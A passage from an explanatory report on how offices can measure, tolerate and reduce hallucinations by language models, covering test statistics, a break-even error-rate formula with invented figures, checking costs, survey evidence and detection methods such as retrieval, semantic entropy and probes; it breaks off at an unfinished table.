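A new version of a model can give more right answers and more wrong ones without changing its headline score. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% right, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, so the share of all questions it got wrong rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Per thousand questions, the new version gave about 18 more right answers and about 18 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed at about 43.4.

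A model update can raise or lower the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. From Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon, accuracy rose by 10 points, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%. Changing a setting can matter too. Carbon's rate was 4% at medium reasoning and 11% at high reasoning. An office should therefore repeat its test when it changes the model, the setting, the instructions or the software that supplies the documents.

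The old and new versions should work on the same contracts so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Some of the contracts should also be new each time, because if staff keep rewriting the instructions until the model does well on the same 300 documents, its score on them will no longer be a fair estimate of how well it will do on the next document. Artificial Analysis had a related reason to drop its published questions, since developers can train models on anything public.

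Small differences in error counts between versions are weak evidence that one is more reliable. Suppose the rate of material errors halved, from 6 in 300 summaries with the old version to 3 in 300 with the new one, on different contracts. Even if both versions were equally reliable, nine errors would split at least that unevenly about half the time.

### What a clean result proves

An office that finds no hallucinations in 300 summaries may conclude that the model doesn't make them. The result is good news, but weaker than that. If the true rate is r, the chance that one summary is clean is 1 − r, and the chance that 300 independent summaries are all clean is (1 − r)^300. At a rate of 1% this is:

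0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

A model that gets one summary in a hundred wrong would still pass the test about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% standard, passing rules out error rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives the approximate limit. To rule out rates above 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 clean summaries.

If errors turn up, the limit is higher. With 3 errors in 300, the observed rate is 1%, but by the same standard the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. Reporting the limit along with the observed rate makes readers less likely to treat a small test as strong evidence.

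These calculations are valid only if the cases are independent, and often they are not. If all 300 contracts come from the same template, the test has in effect covered one document with different names and prices. Three hundred claims from ten summaries are also a much smaller sample than they seem, because one misunderstanding can produce several false claims in the same summary.

The choice between claims and documents matters for another reason. Suppose a model writes reports with 30 citations each, and 0.5% of its citations are false. That sounds low, but if the errors are independent, the chance that a report contains at least one is:

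1 − 0.995^30 ≈ 0.14

About one report in seven would therefore contain at least one false citation. If the errors cluster, fewer reports are affected, but each affected report has more false citations. At the extreme, all the false citations would fall in 0.5% of the reports, and every citation in those reports would be false. The per-citation rate is the same in both cases, so an office that cares about sound reports has to count how many reports contain false citations.

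A target for whole documents can be demanding. If errors are again independent, keeping false citations out of 99% of these reports requires an error rate of no more than about 0.034% per citation, or one in 3,000. Confirming that rate directly would take about 9,000 citations without an error, the number in 300 reports.

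## Working out how much error a task can bear

Suppose an office tests a model on its own contracts and finds a material hallucination in 2% of the summaries. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much a false summary costs the office, what a paralegal would charge for the same work, and how often the paralegal would get it wrong. These factors vary so much between tasks that a rate well within limits for one can be far too high for another.

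### Why tolerance differs between tasks

When a restaurant has a model write its menu, getting the founding year wrong by two years harms hardly anyone, but describing a sauce as free of nuts when it isn't could kill a customer.

The harm from a model's errors can fall on someone other than its user. A financial adviser who uses a model to pick shares for clients passes most of the loss from its mistakes on to them, and so has less reason to check its work than someone investing her own savings. *AI Debt* (2026) argues that studies of productivity miss such harm because they look only at the immediate user, while judges, teachers and clients have to check or reject the poor work that reaches them.

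Some errors are easier to undo than others. A wrong opening time on a shop's website takes a minute to correct, but on 50,000 printed leaflets it stays wrong. Errors also differ in how soon people notice them. A program that calls a function that doesn't exist usually fails the first time someone runs it. If a will names the wrong nephew, the mistake may go unnoticed for thirty years and be found only after the death of the one person who could have corrected it.

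The difficulty of a task is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check the result. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats ease of automatic checking as a property separate from a task's novelty. A routine bug fix and a standard business report are both familiar work, but automatic tests can check the fix, whereas a person has to read the report. A new algorithm is harder to write than the report, but easier to check if it comes with good tests.

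People make mistakes too, and their error rates vary widely between tasks. *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (Ross, 2015) describes a study at a Houston medical centre that found 92 error events in 1,887,751 medication orders, or about 5 per 100,000. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) cites human error rates of 10 to 14% for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays in a research setting. A model that erred on 5% of cases would improve on the human rate for reading the X-rays, but its error rate would be about 1,000 times the one in the Houston study.

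But part of that gap comes from how researchers count errors. The knee study compared each reading with an expert's, while a count of error events includes only the errors someone discovered. A hospital that rereads every line of a model's work but takes its pharmacists' error rate from an incident log will make the model look worse than it is.

How much error a task can bear also depends on whether the errors are independent. A model's mistakes will mostly be scattered if it writes 5,000 unrelated product descriptions, but if it applies one new tax rule to 5,000 payslips, a single misreading can make all of them wrong.

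Finally, some work needs a person who will answer for it. Banks rely on an auditor's signature partly because a careless auditor can lose her licence, whereas nobody has to vouch for a list of possible biscuit names. When a model did part of the work, it isn't always clear who should answer for it. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys on medical care that involves AI, in which the public mostly held physicians responsible for harm, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. According to Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, where someone is accountable, a model's output is only a draft, and the gain is the time saved in drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft is right.

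### The break-even error rate

Most of these differences can go into one comparison of costs. For a single piece of work, let:

- W be the cost of having a person do it, and q the chance that the person's version contains an error nobody catches;
- H be the harm done by an uncaught error;
- m be the cost of running the model, and c the cost of checking its draft;
- d be the detection rate, the share of hallucinations that the check catches, and R the cost of repairing one;
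- p be the chance that the model's draft contains a material hallucination.

The person's version costs W + qH on average. The model's version costs m + c every time. If the draft contains a hallucination, the checker either catches it, which adds R, or misses it, which adds H:

average cost with the model = m + c + p × ((1 − d)H + dR)

The model is the cheaper choice when this is less than W + qH, which gives:

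p < (W + qH − m − c) / ((1 − d)H + dR)

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. Here it is for three tasks, one of them with two kinds of checking. All the inputs are invented, and the amounts are in pounds.

| Task | W | q | H | m | c | d | R | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 50 | 0.02 | 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 88% |
| Summary of a patient's doses | 50 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.6% |
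| Legal brief, careful check | 400 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 5 | 100 | 0.95 | 50 | 30% |
| Legal brief, skimmed | 400 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 5 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 | 2.5% |

For the advertising copy, the numerator is 50 + 2 − 1 − 5 = 46 and the denominator is 50 + 2.5 = 52.5, so the model is worth using unless more than about seven drafts in eight contain a material hallucination. For the dose summary, the numerator is larger, at 129, but the denominator is 20,016, and nearly all of that is harm from the fifth of errors that the checker misses.

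The firm gains nothing at the break-even rate, so 88% is not a suitable target. If one in ten advertisements contains a hallucination, the model's version costs about £11, compared with £52 for the copywriter's. If one in a hundred dose summaries contains a hallucination, the model's version costs about £221, compared with £150 for the human-written one.

In the legal brief example, replacing a careful check with a skim, with nothing else changed, lowers the break-even hallucination rate by a factor of twelve. If a model hallucinates in 5% of briefs, each brief costs about £157 with a careful check and about £816 with a skim, compared with £420 for a lawyer to write it. The skim saves £90 of checking but adds almost £750 in expected harm and repairs. It is cheaper than the careful check only if the model hallucinates in fewer than about 0.6% of briefs.

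If nobody checks, then c and d are both zero and the formula becomes:

p < q + (W − m)/H

The highest acceptable error rate for a model used unattended is a person's error rate plus an allowance for the labour the model saves. This allowance shrinks almost to zero as errors become more harmful. The limit is 51% for advertising copy but 0.15% for dose summaries, where the pharmacist's own error rate is 0.1%. For the legal brief, the limit is 2.1% without checking and 2.5% with skimming, so skimming barely helps.

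The result depends heavily on d, which is hard to know. If the careful lawyer catches 90% of hallucinations instead of 95%, the break-even rate for the brief drops from 30% to about 15%. The formula also leaves out a model's other faults. If the model's drafts omit things that a person's would include, m should include the expected cost of those omissions.

### What the formula leaves out

At the 30% break-even rate for carefully checked briefs, 1.5% of briefs would reach the court with a false statement in them, compared with 0.1% if the lawyer worked alone. This fifteenfold increase counts as breaking even because the labour saved is worth as much as the extra harm. The arithmetic is sound, but it would persuade few judges.

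One reason is that the firm may have counted only its own losses. Suppose an uncaught error costs the firm £20,000 and its client another £200,000. Counting both losses raises H to £220,000 and lowers the break-even rate from 30% to about 4.7%. A firm that never has to pay for the client's loss has no financial reason to use the lower rate.

An average can also hide rare disasters. An average harm of £100,000 from a wrong dose summary could mean that every error costs about that much, or that 999 errors in 1,000 do nothing and the other one costs £100 million. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but a small clinic would survive a £100,000 error and close after a £100 million one. If a test turned up a dozen errors, all of them would probably be harmless, so the clinic would have no warning of the larger loss.

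Correlated errors cause a similar problem. As with the 200 contracts that shared an unusual clause, the expected number of errors does not show whether they will all come at once, and a payroll office staffed to correct 50 wrong payslips cannot correct 5,000 before employees' rent is due. Correlation between the model's errors and the checker's can also lower the detection rate, because a checker who is confused by the same passages that cause the model's errors will miss the errors that matter most. People seem to allow for this poorly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists treated an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent when they were not.

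Some duties don't belong in the calculation. A defendant is entitled to a judge who has considered the case, no matter how much money the court would save without one. It is better to identify such duties first, and to use the formula only for work that an office is free to hand over.

### The economics of checking

Economists have begun to treat checking as the scarce part of work done with AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two conditions for handing over a task safely. The machine must do it for less than a person's wage, and a person must be able to verify the result for less than the most anyone would pay for that safety. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks meet the first condition, but human time does not get cheaper with it. The paper's cost of verifying a task is:

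cost to verify = w × t / S

Here w is the checker's wage, t is the time until the result is known, and S is the checker's experience. For t, the paper contrasts a compiler error, which appears in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which takes years to succeed or fail. An expert can foresee a result without waiting for it. But experts are also paid more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, checking gets more expensive. Suppose an expert has four times a novice's experience and needs a quarter of the time, but earns eight times the wage. Her check then costs twice as much as the novice's.

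The formula is less convincing for hallucination than for the strategic decisions it seems designed for. It may take ten years to learn whether investing in a start-up was wise, but anyone can find out in an afternoon whether the start-up has the patent that a model's memo says it has. For hallucination, the delay that matters is the time until somebody discovers the false statement, and checking can shorten it. The paper does allow for "easy verification", and gives the example of mathematical proofs, which people can verify without retracing how the machine found them.

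Firms tend to hire experts to check work where an error would cost the firm a lot, as in healthcare and finance, and to leave work unchecked where the harm is spread thinly over other people. Using a second model as the checker is cheaper than hiring an expert, but if it shares the first model's weaknesses, the work will seem more thoroughly checked than it is.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who may do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. Their ingredients are close to those of the break-even formula, except that a worker who catches an error redoes the whole task. In their illustrative figures the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs her 6, while for her employer the amounts are 14 and 12. Suppose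 that doing the task by hand costs her 3 in effort, of which the employer feels 30%. By hand, she can expect 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 3 = 1.5. The other outcomes follow in the same way:

| What the worker does | Value to her | Value to her employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Hands it over, no check | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Hands it over and checks, catching 56% of errors | 3.9 | 8.4 |

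A worker who is good at spotting errors will choose to check, and both she and her employer gain. The model's parameter for this skill is 1 in the last row. If it is below about 0.19, checking isn't worth her effort, so she hands the task over unchecked and the employer is worse off than before the AI arrived. This is her best choice given what she stands to lose. In this model, handing over only part of the work is never the best choice, so a slight change in skill can move someone from doing the whole task by hand to handing it all over. Real workers probably change less abruptly, but an employer who assumes careful checks in the break-even formula should ask whether the checker has any reason to make them.

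Checking takes less work if people can tell which outputs need it. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a user who knows only a system's average quality with one who can see how reliable it is in each case. The second user can benefit from the system even in fields where its average quality is too low for the first to adopt it. For example, an office can benefit in this way by having a model summarise ordinary contracts and giving those with handwritten changes to people.

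### Whether a model should match people or beat them

In surveys, people tend to demand that medical AI do better than the staff it would assist or replace. For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) sent questionnaires to 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. In one case, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain to refer, and refers 84 of every 100 true emergencies. The physicians wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need it, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. Only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied, so the exact figures are uncertain.

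Requiring a system to catch every emergency makes little sense on its own, because the system can do so by declaring everybody sick, as Rasmus Arvidsson observes in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. Other groups also set high standards. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, 30.3% of the Australian dermatologists surveyed said an AI's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist, a standard that nearly all dermatologists fail by definition.

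On the first day that Lenskjold and colleagues' Copenhagen hospital used an AI to grade knee X-rays, the system misclassified the first patient. The team was surprised by how sceptical they became, so they asked staff in the department how much error they would accept. The 44 staff whose answers they analysed would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI. In earlier testing the system had erred in 13% of cases, about the same as human readers, so neither the AI nor many of their colleagues met the staff's standards.

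A model that is no more accurate than people, or even slightly less accurate, may still be worth using for its other benefits. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that a modestly accurate model can be valuable if it eases workload and expands access to care. Lenskjold and colleagues likewise conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it keeps to reasonable standards and supports short-staffed departments. Requiring higher accuracy can also harm patients by delaying the use of a helpful model. If an AI caught 90 of 100 emergencies with no more false alarms than the nurse, a hospital that kept relying on the nurse until an AI could catch 95 would miss six more emergencies in every hundred during the wait.

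The formula for unattended use supports this side, because its limit is the human rate plus an allowance. But there are sound reasons to require more of a model. Its errors may be correlated, so that its bad days are much worse than a person's. The measured rate is also uncertain. A hospital using the rule of dividing 3 by the number of clean cases would need about 470 dose summaries without a hallucination to be fairly sure that the rate was below the 0.6% limit. An error may also do more damage when a machine makes it, for instance because patients stop trusting the clinic. If a wrong dose summary costs £200,000 when it comes from a model and £100,000 when it comes from a pharmacist, the limit for unattended use drops from 0.15% to about 0.07%, so the model needs a lower error rate than the pharmacist's 0.1%.

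These are reasons for a margin that varies by task, rather than for a general rule that machines must outperform people. Such a rule would lose most of the benefit of using models for advertising copy.

### How people judge a machine's mistakes

The evidence that people punish machines more than other people for the same mistake is less settled than the surveys suggest. Early experiments did find this pattern, which is called algorithm aversion. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes one explanation, which is that people expect machines to be perfect and so take any error as proof of a basic defect, while they blame a person's error on circumstances. *The guarded engagement loop* notes that reactions varied more in later studies, depending on the task, the user's expertise and how easily the user could verify the output.

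Some of the harsher treatment may be caution. In the two experiments of *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants took longer to evaluate advice from an AI than from a person. According to a statistical model of their choices, they wanted more evidence before accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Employers worried about unchecked hallucinations would welcome this caution.

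*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a small study of computer science students, found no consistent difference in how they reacted to mistakes by tutors they believed were human and tutors they believed were AI. One student excused a supposedly human tutor who had marked a right answer wrong, saying that humans make mistakes, and another excused the AI because it doesn't remember much.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people would bid to use an AI tool after seeing it make errors. The experiment showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%,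 70% or 50% of the time, and who cared only about the average payoff, would have bid up to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Participants bid less than the tool's record justified, but their bids fell by less than the expected payoff did as failures increased. The low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own ability to write the instructions. The experiment didn't test reactions to a person doing the same task, so it can't show whether participants would have forgiven a person more.

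The kind of error seems to matter in some settings. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated a system lower when it missed people a human would easily have seen than when its misses were understandable. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found that people predict an AI's performance from what humans find hard, even on mathematics problems where human difficulty did not predict ChatGPT's results. Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern but found that failures on the simplest diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on complex ones.

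People may judge hallucinations more harshly than other errors. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants were more willing to use a chatbot again after a factual error than after a hallucination, though both are false statements and would do the same harm in many offices. A firm should include customers' reactions in H, but they are a poor measure of the harm an error does to anyone else.

### Ratings for occupations and the tasks inside them

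The O\*NET database has a rough measure of harm per error. It asks workers how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was hard to correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, which compiles the answers, gives an average of 3.03 across 894 occupations. The extremes are family physicians and short-term substitute teachers:

| Occupation | Consequence of error (1–5) |
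|---|---|
| Family medicine physicians | 4.97 |
| Pharmacists | 4.83 |
| Nuclear power reactor operators | 4.61 |
| Motorcycle mechanics | 4.61 |
| Interpreters and translators | 3.6 |
| Chief executives | 3.0 |
| Order clerks | 1.61 |
| Poets, lyricists and creative writers | 1.57 |
| Tutors | 1.38 |
| Substitute teachers, short-term | 1.33 |

The order is mostly sensible, but the numbers can't be used as H. The scale rates a mechanic and a reactor operator equally because both are near the top of it, even though a loose brake can kill a rider and a reactor operator's mistake can endanger a region. In the invented examples above, a wrong dose did a thousand times as much harm as a false line in an advertisement, but the pharmacist's rating is only about three times the creative writer's. The question also covers only mistakes that are hard to correct, so a job can get a high score even if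 nearly all its mistakes are easy to fix.

O\*NET separately asks how important it is to be exact. The average score is 4.17, according to Singulariki, and no occupation scores below 2.32. Workers in most jobs evidently care about accuracy, even in many where a mistake does little damage. An employer who asks staff whether accuracy matters will learn little about how much error the work can bear, since they will say it does.

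A more basic limitation is that O\*NET's *Work Context* file rates whole occupations, not the tasks in them. Pharmacists do much more than handle doses. The task list on Virginia Career VIEW, which draws on O\*NET, also includes publishing educational information and training people to use blood pressure devices. Suppose a pharmacist has a model write an invitation to a training session. Writing it herself would cost £30 and carry a 2% chance of an uncaught error. An uncaught error, such as the wrong room, would do £100 of harm. The model costs £1, and a quick check of its draft costs £2 and catches half the errors, which cost £5 each to fix. The break-even error rate is 29/52.5, or about 55%, nearly ninety times the rate for her dose summaries.

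A job with a low rating can also include a task that bears little error. A copywriter whose slogans can bear an 88% error rate may also have to write the allergy information in a food advertisement. If writing that line by hand costs £50 and carries a 0.1% chance of an uncaught error that does £50,000 of harm, and a £20 check of the model's version catches 80% of errors, the break-even error rate is about 0.8%. On these invented figures, the copywriter's riskiest task can bear almost as little error as the pharmacist's riskiest task. The pharmacist's safest task has a tolerance close to that of ordinary advertising work.

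How often a worker does each task matters as much as which tasks are on the list. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows that a system does worse in use than on a benchmark exactly when an organisation's most frequent tasks are the ones the system handles worst. One pharmacist may spend the day working out doses in a hospital, while another who runs a public health campaign may spend it writing leaflets and invitations. Both have the same rating of 4.83, but a model that is useless to the first could do most of the second one's writing.

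## Lowering the rate and catching what remains

Suppose a model invents something material in 2% of contract summaries, and the office has worked out that it can tolerate only 0.5%. The office can make the model hallucinate less or catch more of the false statements before a client reads them. Changes to the task and the instructions are cheapest, so most offices will try those before adding automatic checks and human reviewers. All of these measures lead to some refused questions, delay or extra labour.

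### Narrowing the task

A free-form summary can contain an error in any sentence. The office can instead ask the model to fill in eight fields, such as the parties, the price and the notice period, and accept "not stated" in each. The model then has fewer places to invent something, and a checker has eight things to look up. The office can also narrow the task by having people handle contracts with handwritten changes.

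At the extreme, a system writes no prose. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI launched in September 2026 with a claim of no hallucinations, only classifies, routes and scores. Such a system can still attach the label "has a notice clause" to a contract without one, which misleads the client as much as a false sentence would. The consultant Neely (2026), in *TypeSafe AI Jev*, is therefore too generous in arguing that the claim is close to true by definition. Fixed labels do make errors easier to count, since each label is either right or wrong. Neely also points out that such a system leaves no written reasoning. A model's reasoning text is an imperfect record of how it reached an answer, but outsiders have little else to audit, and the law requires reasons for some decisions.

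### Retrieval with citations

Retrieval gives the model documents to answer from, so that it depends less on recall. Software commonly splits the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them and cite them. The model's weights do not change, so the office can update its documents without retraining anything. If no passage contains the answer, the model has a clear reason to decline. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* stresses this benefit for medical use.

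Retrieval works very well for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. That is close to the highest achievable score, because about 3% of the test's items are faulty.

Their own benchmark is much harder. It has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming, and another model plays a user who asks follow-up questions. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tried, had a hallucination rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. That model is a year old and the questions were meant to be difficult, so neither figure describes everyday use today. Still, the comparison shows that search can remove many hallucinations and leave many behind. Rates also rose in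 later turns because models built on their earlier errors, which is a reason to start a new conversation for each contract.

In many of the remaining errors, a model cited a real source for something it did not contain. In one example, a model cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper says that the answers should not change over time. A checker who only confirmed that the paper existed would have approved the claim.

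Retrieval can also fetch the wrong passage. If the software finds the cleaning contract but misses a later amendment, the model may accurately report a notice period that no longer applies. Somebody has to maintain the collection and remove outdated versions. Each search also adds some delay.

If a model summarizing a contract has to quote the clause behind every term in its summary, ordinary software can search the contract for those exact words and reject any summary with a quotation that isn't there. This check will miss a genuine quotation that doesn't support the claim beside it, and it will reject some sound summaries of badly scanned contracts.

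### Permission and training to abstain

The simplest way to reduce guessing is to tell the model it may decline to answer. In the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues, one such instruction turned most of the persistent confident errors into admissions of doubt. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that leading models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the instructions warned of severe penalties for errors. They concluded that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over none.

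They therefore changed the training reward to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, much like the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. On logic puzzles, models trained with a low λ answered readily, and raising λ made them more cautious. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

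This kind of training need not make a model less accurate. *KARL* (2026) used a reward that takes account of what the model knows, and reduced the hallucination rates of two small open models by 38.6% and 20.3% on a set of factual questions. Both models' accuracy rose slightly. The paper also describes an "abstention trap", in which a model that fails most questions early in training learns to decline to answer too readily.

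Other parts of later training can have the opposite effect. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on 22,267 trivia questions, before and after each model's later training. Confident wrong answers, meaning those with an average token probability of at least 95%, were 10 to 35 times as common afterwards. In one model, limiting how far training could widen the gap between preferred and rejected answers cut these errors by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

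Most offices cannot retrain a leading model, but they can choose one that declines to answer some questions. The current list from Artificial Analysis shows that a low hallucination rate does not imply wide knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has a rate of 8%, just behind two versions of Gemini 4. A model that small cannot know many of the answers, so its rate is presumably low because it often declines to answer.

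When a model refuses to answer a question, someone has to look up the answer. Gemini 4 Argon correctly answers about half of the questions, so a researcher who needs six minutes to look up each of the rest would spend about five hours per hundred questions.

### Tools that look up or calculate

A model can leave a calculation to software. To add up twelve invoices, it writes a request containing the amounts, a program adds them, and the total goes into the model's input. A program can also retrieve anything an office already stores, such as a policy number or a delivery date, so that the model can copy the value and doesn't need to guess it.

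Errors can still enter before and after the tool runs. The model may send eleven invoice amounts instead of twelve, look up the wrong customer, or misreport the result. Software can catch misreported results by comparing the model's text with the tool's log, but it can't detect a missing invoice from the log unless someone has specified how many to expect.

Lookups are especially useful in programming. Fan and colleagues counted hallucinations such as a call to "read_jsonl", a function the pandas library does not have. A program can compare every function name with the library's index in a fraction of a second. The main drawback is the work of connecting each tool and deciding what the model may do with it, since a tool that can change a customer's record can also spread an error.

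### Semantic entropy

Some detectors judge an answer without consulting any source. Semantic entropy, one of the best known, measures how much a model's answers disagree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors, such as the answers about sotorasib that changed from one attempt to the next.

1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for its answers to vary. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples.
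2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "The notice period is thirty days" and "Either side must give thirty days' notice" do. Another language model, or a smaller program trained for the purpose, makes these comparisons.
3. Divide the number of answers in each group by the total to get its share, p.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p ln p

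Suppose that seven of ten answers give a notice period of thirty days, two give sixty days, and one reports that the contract sets no notice period:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by that maximum to get a score from 0 to 1, which here is 0.35. The office picks a threshold, and the software withholds any answer that scores above it or sends that answer to a person. The score does not show which group of answers is right, and for the cleaning contract the correct answer is the one that appeared only once.

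Grouping by meaning stops the method from treating "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement, but the grouping can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only 1998. The method put these in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed on the wording alone.

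The method cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. If all ten answers wrongly give thirty days, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 is 0. Ten matching answers that correctly report a clause in the contract get the same score, because the formula uses only the sizes of the groups. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Repeated errors are common in some models. When Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to questions that models had answered wrongly but with almost complete certainty, the models repeated 68.4% of the errors unchanged. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found a similar weakness in several detectors across 16 models. The detectors' scores separated stable answers from unstable ones much better than correct answers from incorrect ones.

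Recent estimates of how well semantic entropy works vary widely. Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but 0.51, hardly better than guessing, after later training. Not all later training can have this effect, because Farquhar and colleagues got their 0.79 from models that had been trained further. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. With five samples per question, semantic entropy scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on question answering and between 0.52 and 0.56 on news summaries. An office that wants to use semantic entropy should first test it on summaries with known errors.

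Long answers pose a further problem because false claims tend to come in runs. In tests on small models, *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were nearly four times as numerous as the first ones. Once the invented notice clause is in the text, further statements about how to give notice follow from it, so the model's answers about them may agree with one another.

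Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computing as generating one, and ten answers form 45 pairs to compare. The software can generate the answers in parallel, which limits the delay but does not reduce the cost.

### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model writes. At each token, this activity includes a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucination:

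p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers fit the probe's weights w on text with the true and false parts marked. The model already computes the hidden state h, so a simple probe adds almost no delay and can flag a false name before the sentence ends.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on about 25,000 answers in which Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, had marked names, dates and citations as supported or unsupported. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87 and a version that also adjusts the model slightly reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The labels contain errors, since a human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50.

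At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true items, the better probe caught about 72% of the fabricated ones. In a memo with 100 names, dates and citations, 5 of them fabricated, the probe would flag three or four of the fabrications and nine or ten true items. A reviewer would look up about 13 items instead of 100 and miss one or two fabrications. Using the probe to make the model stop and abstain was less successful. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff Obeso and colleagues consider impractical.

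Other results are less favourable to probes. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), measures of the model's confidence in its output beat probes on every model with more than 410 million weights. The type of text may explain part of the conflict. Obeso and colleagues saw the largest gains on long answers, but token-level entropy (0.94) beat the simple probe (0.92) on trivia questions to the smaller of their two main models. According to *Detection Without Correction*, probes do have the advantage that they can give a warning before the model has written anything. The paper also found that pushing the model's activity along the direction a probe had identified did not correct the errors, so a probe may detect errors without offering a way to fix them.

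Customers usually cannot read the internal activity of commercial models. However, Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected hallucinations in another model's text almost as well, with scores typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An office could therefore run finished drafts through an open model with a probe attached, though this would add a step.

None of these detectors looks reliable enough for contract summaries. Li and colleagues' best result was 0.93, for a probe designed to detect faulty requests to tools, but on news summaries no detector scored above 0.70 on any of their four main models. When the source document is available, it makes more sense to compare the summary with it.

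### Which errors the methods catch and correct

Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using two small open models and factual questions without documents. They sorted the errors with their rewording test into semantic illusions, which some rewording corrects, confabulations, which stay wrong and confident throughout, and expressed uncertainty. The methods saw only the original questions. These are the averages for the seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty:

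| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
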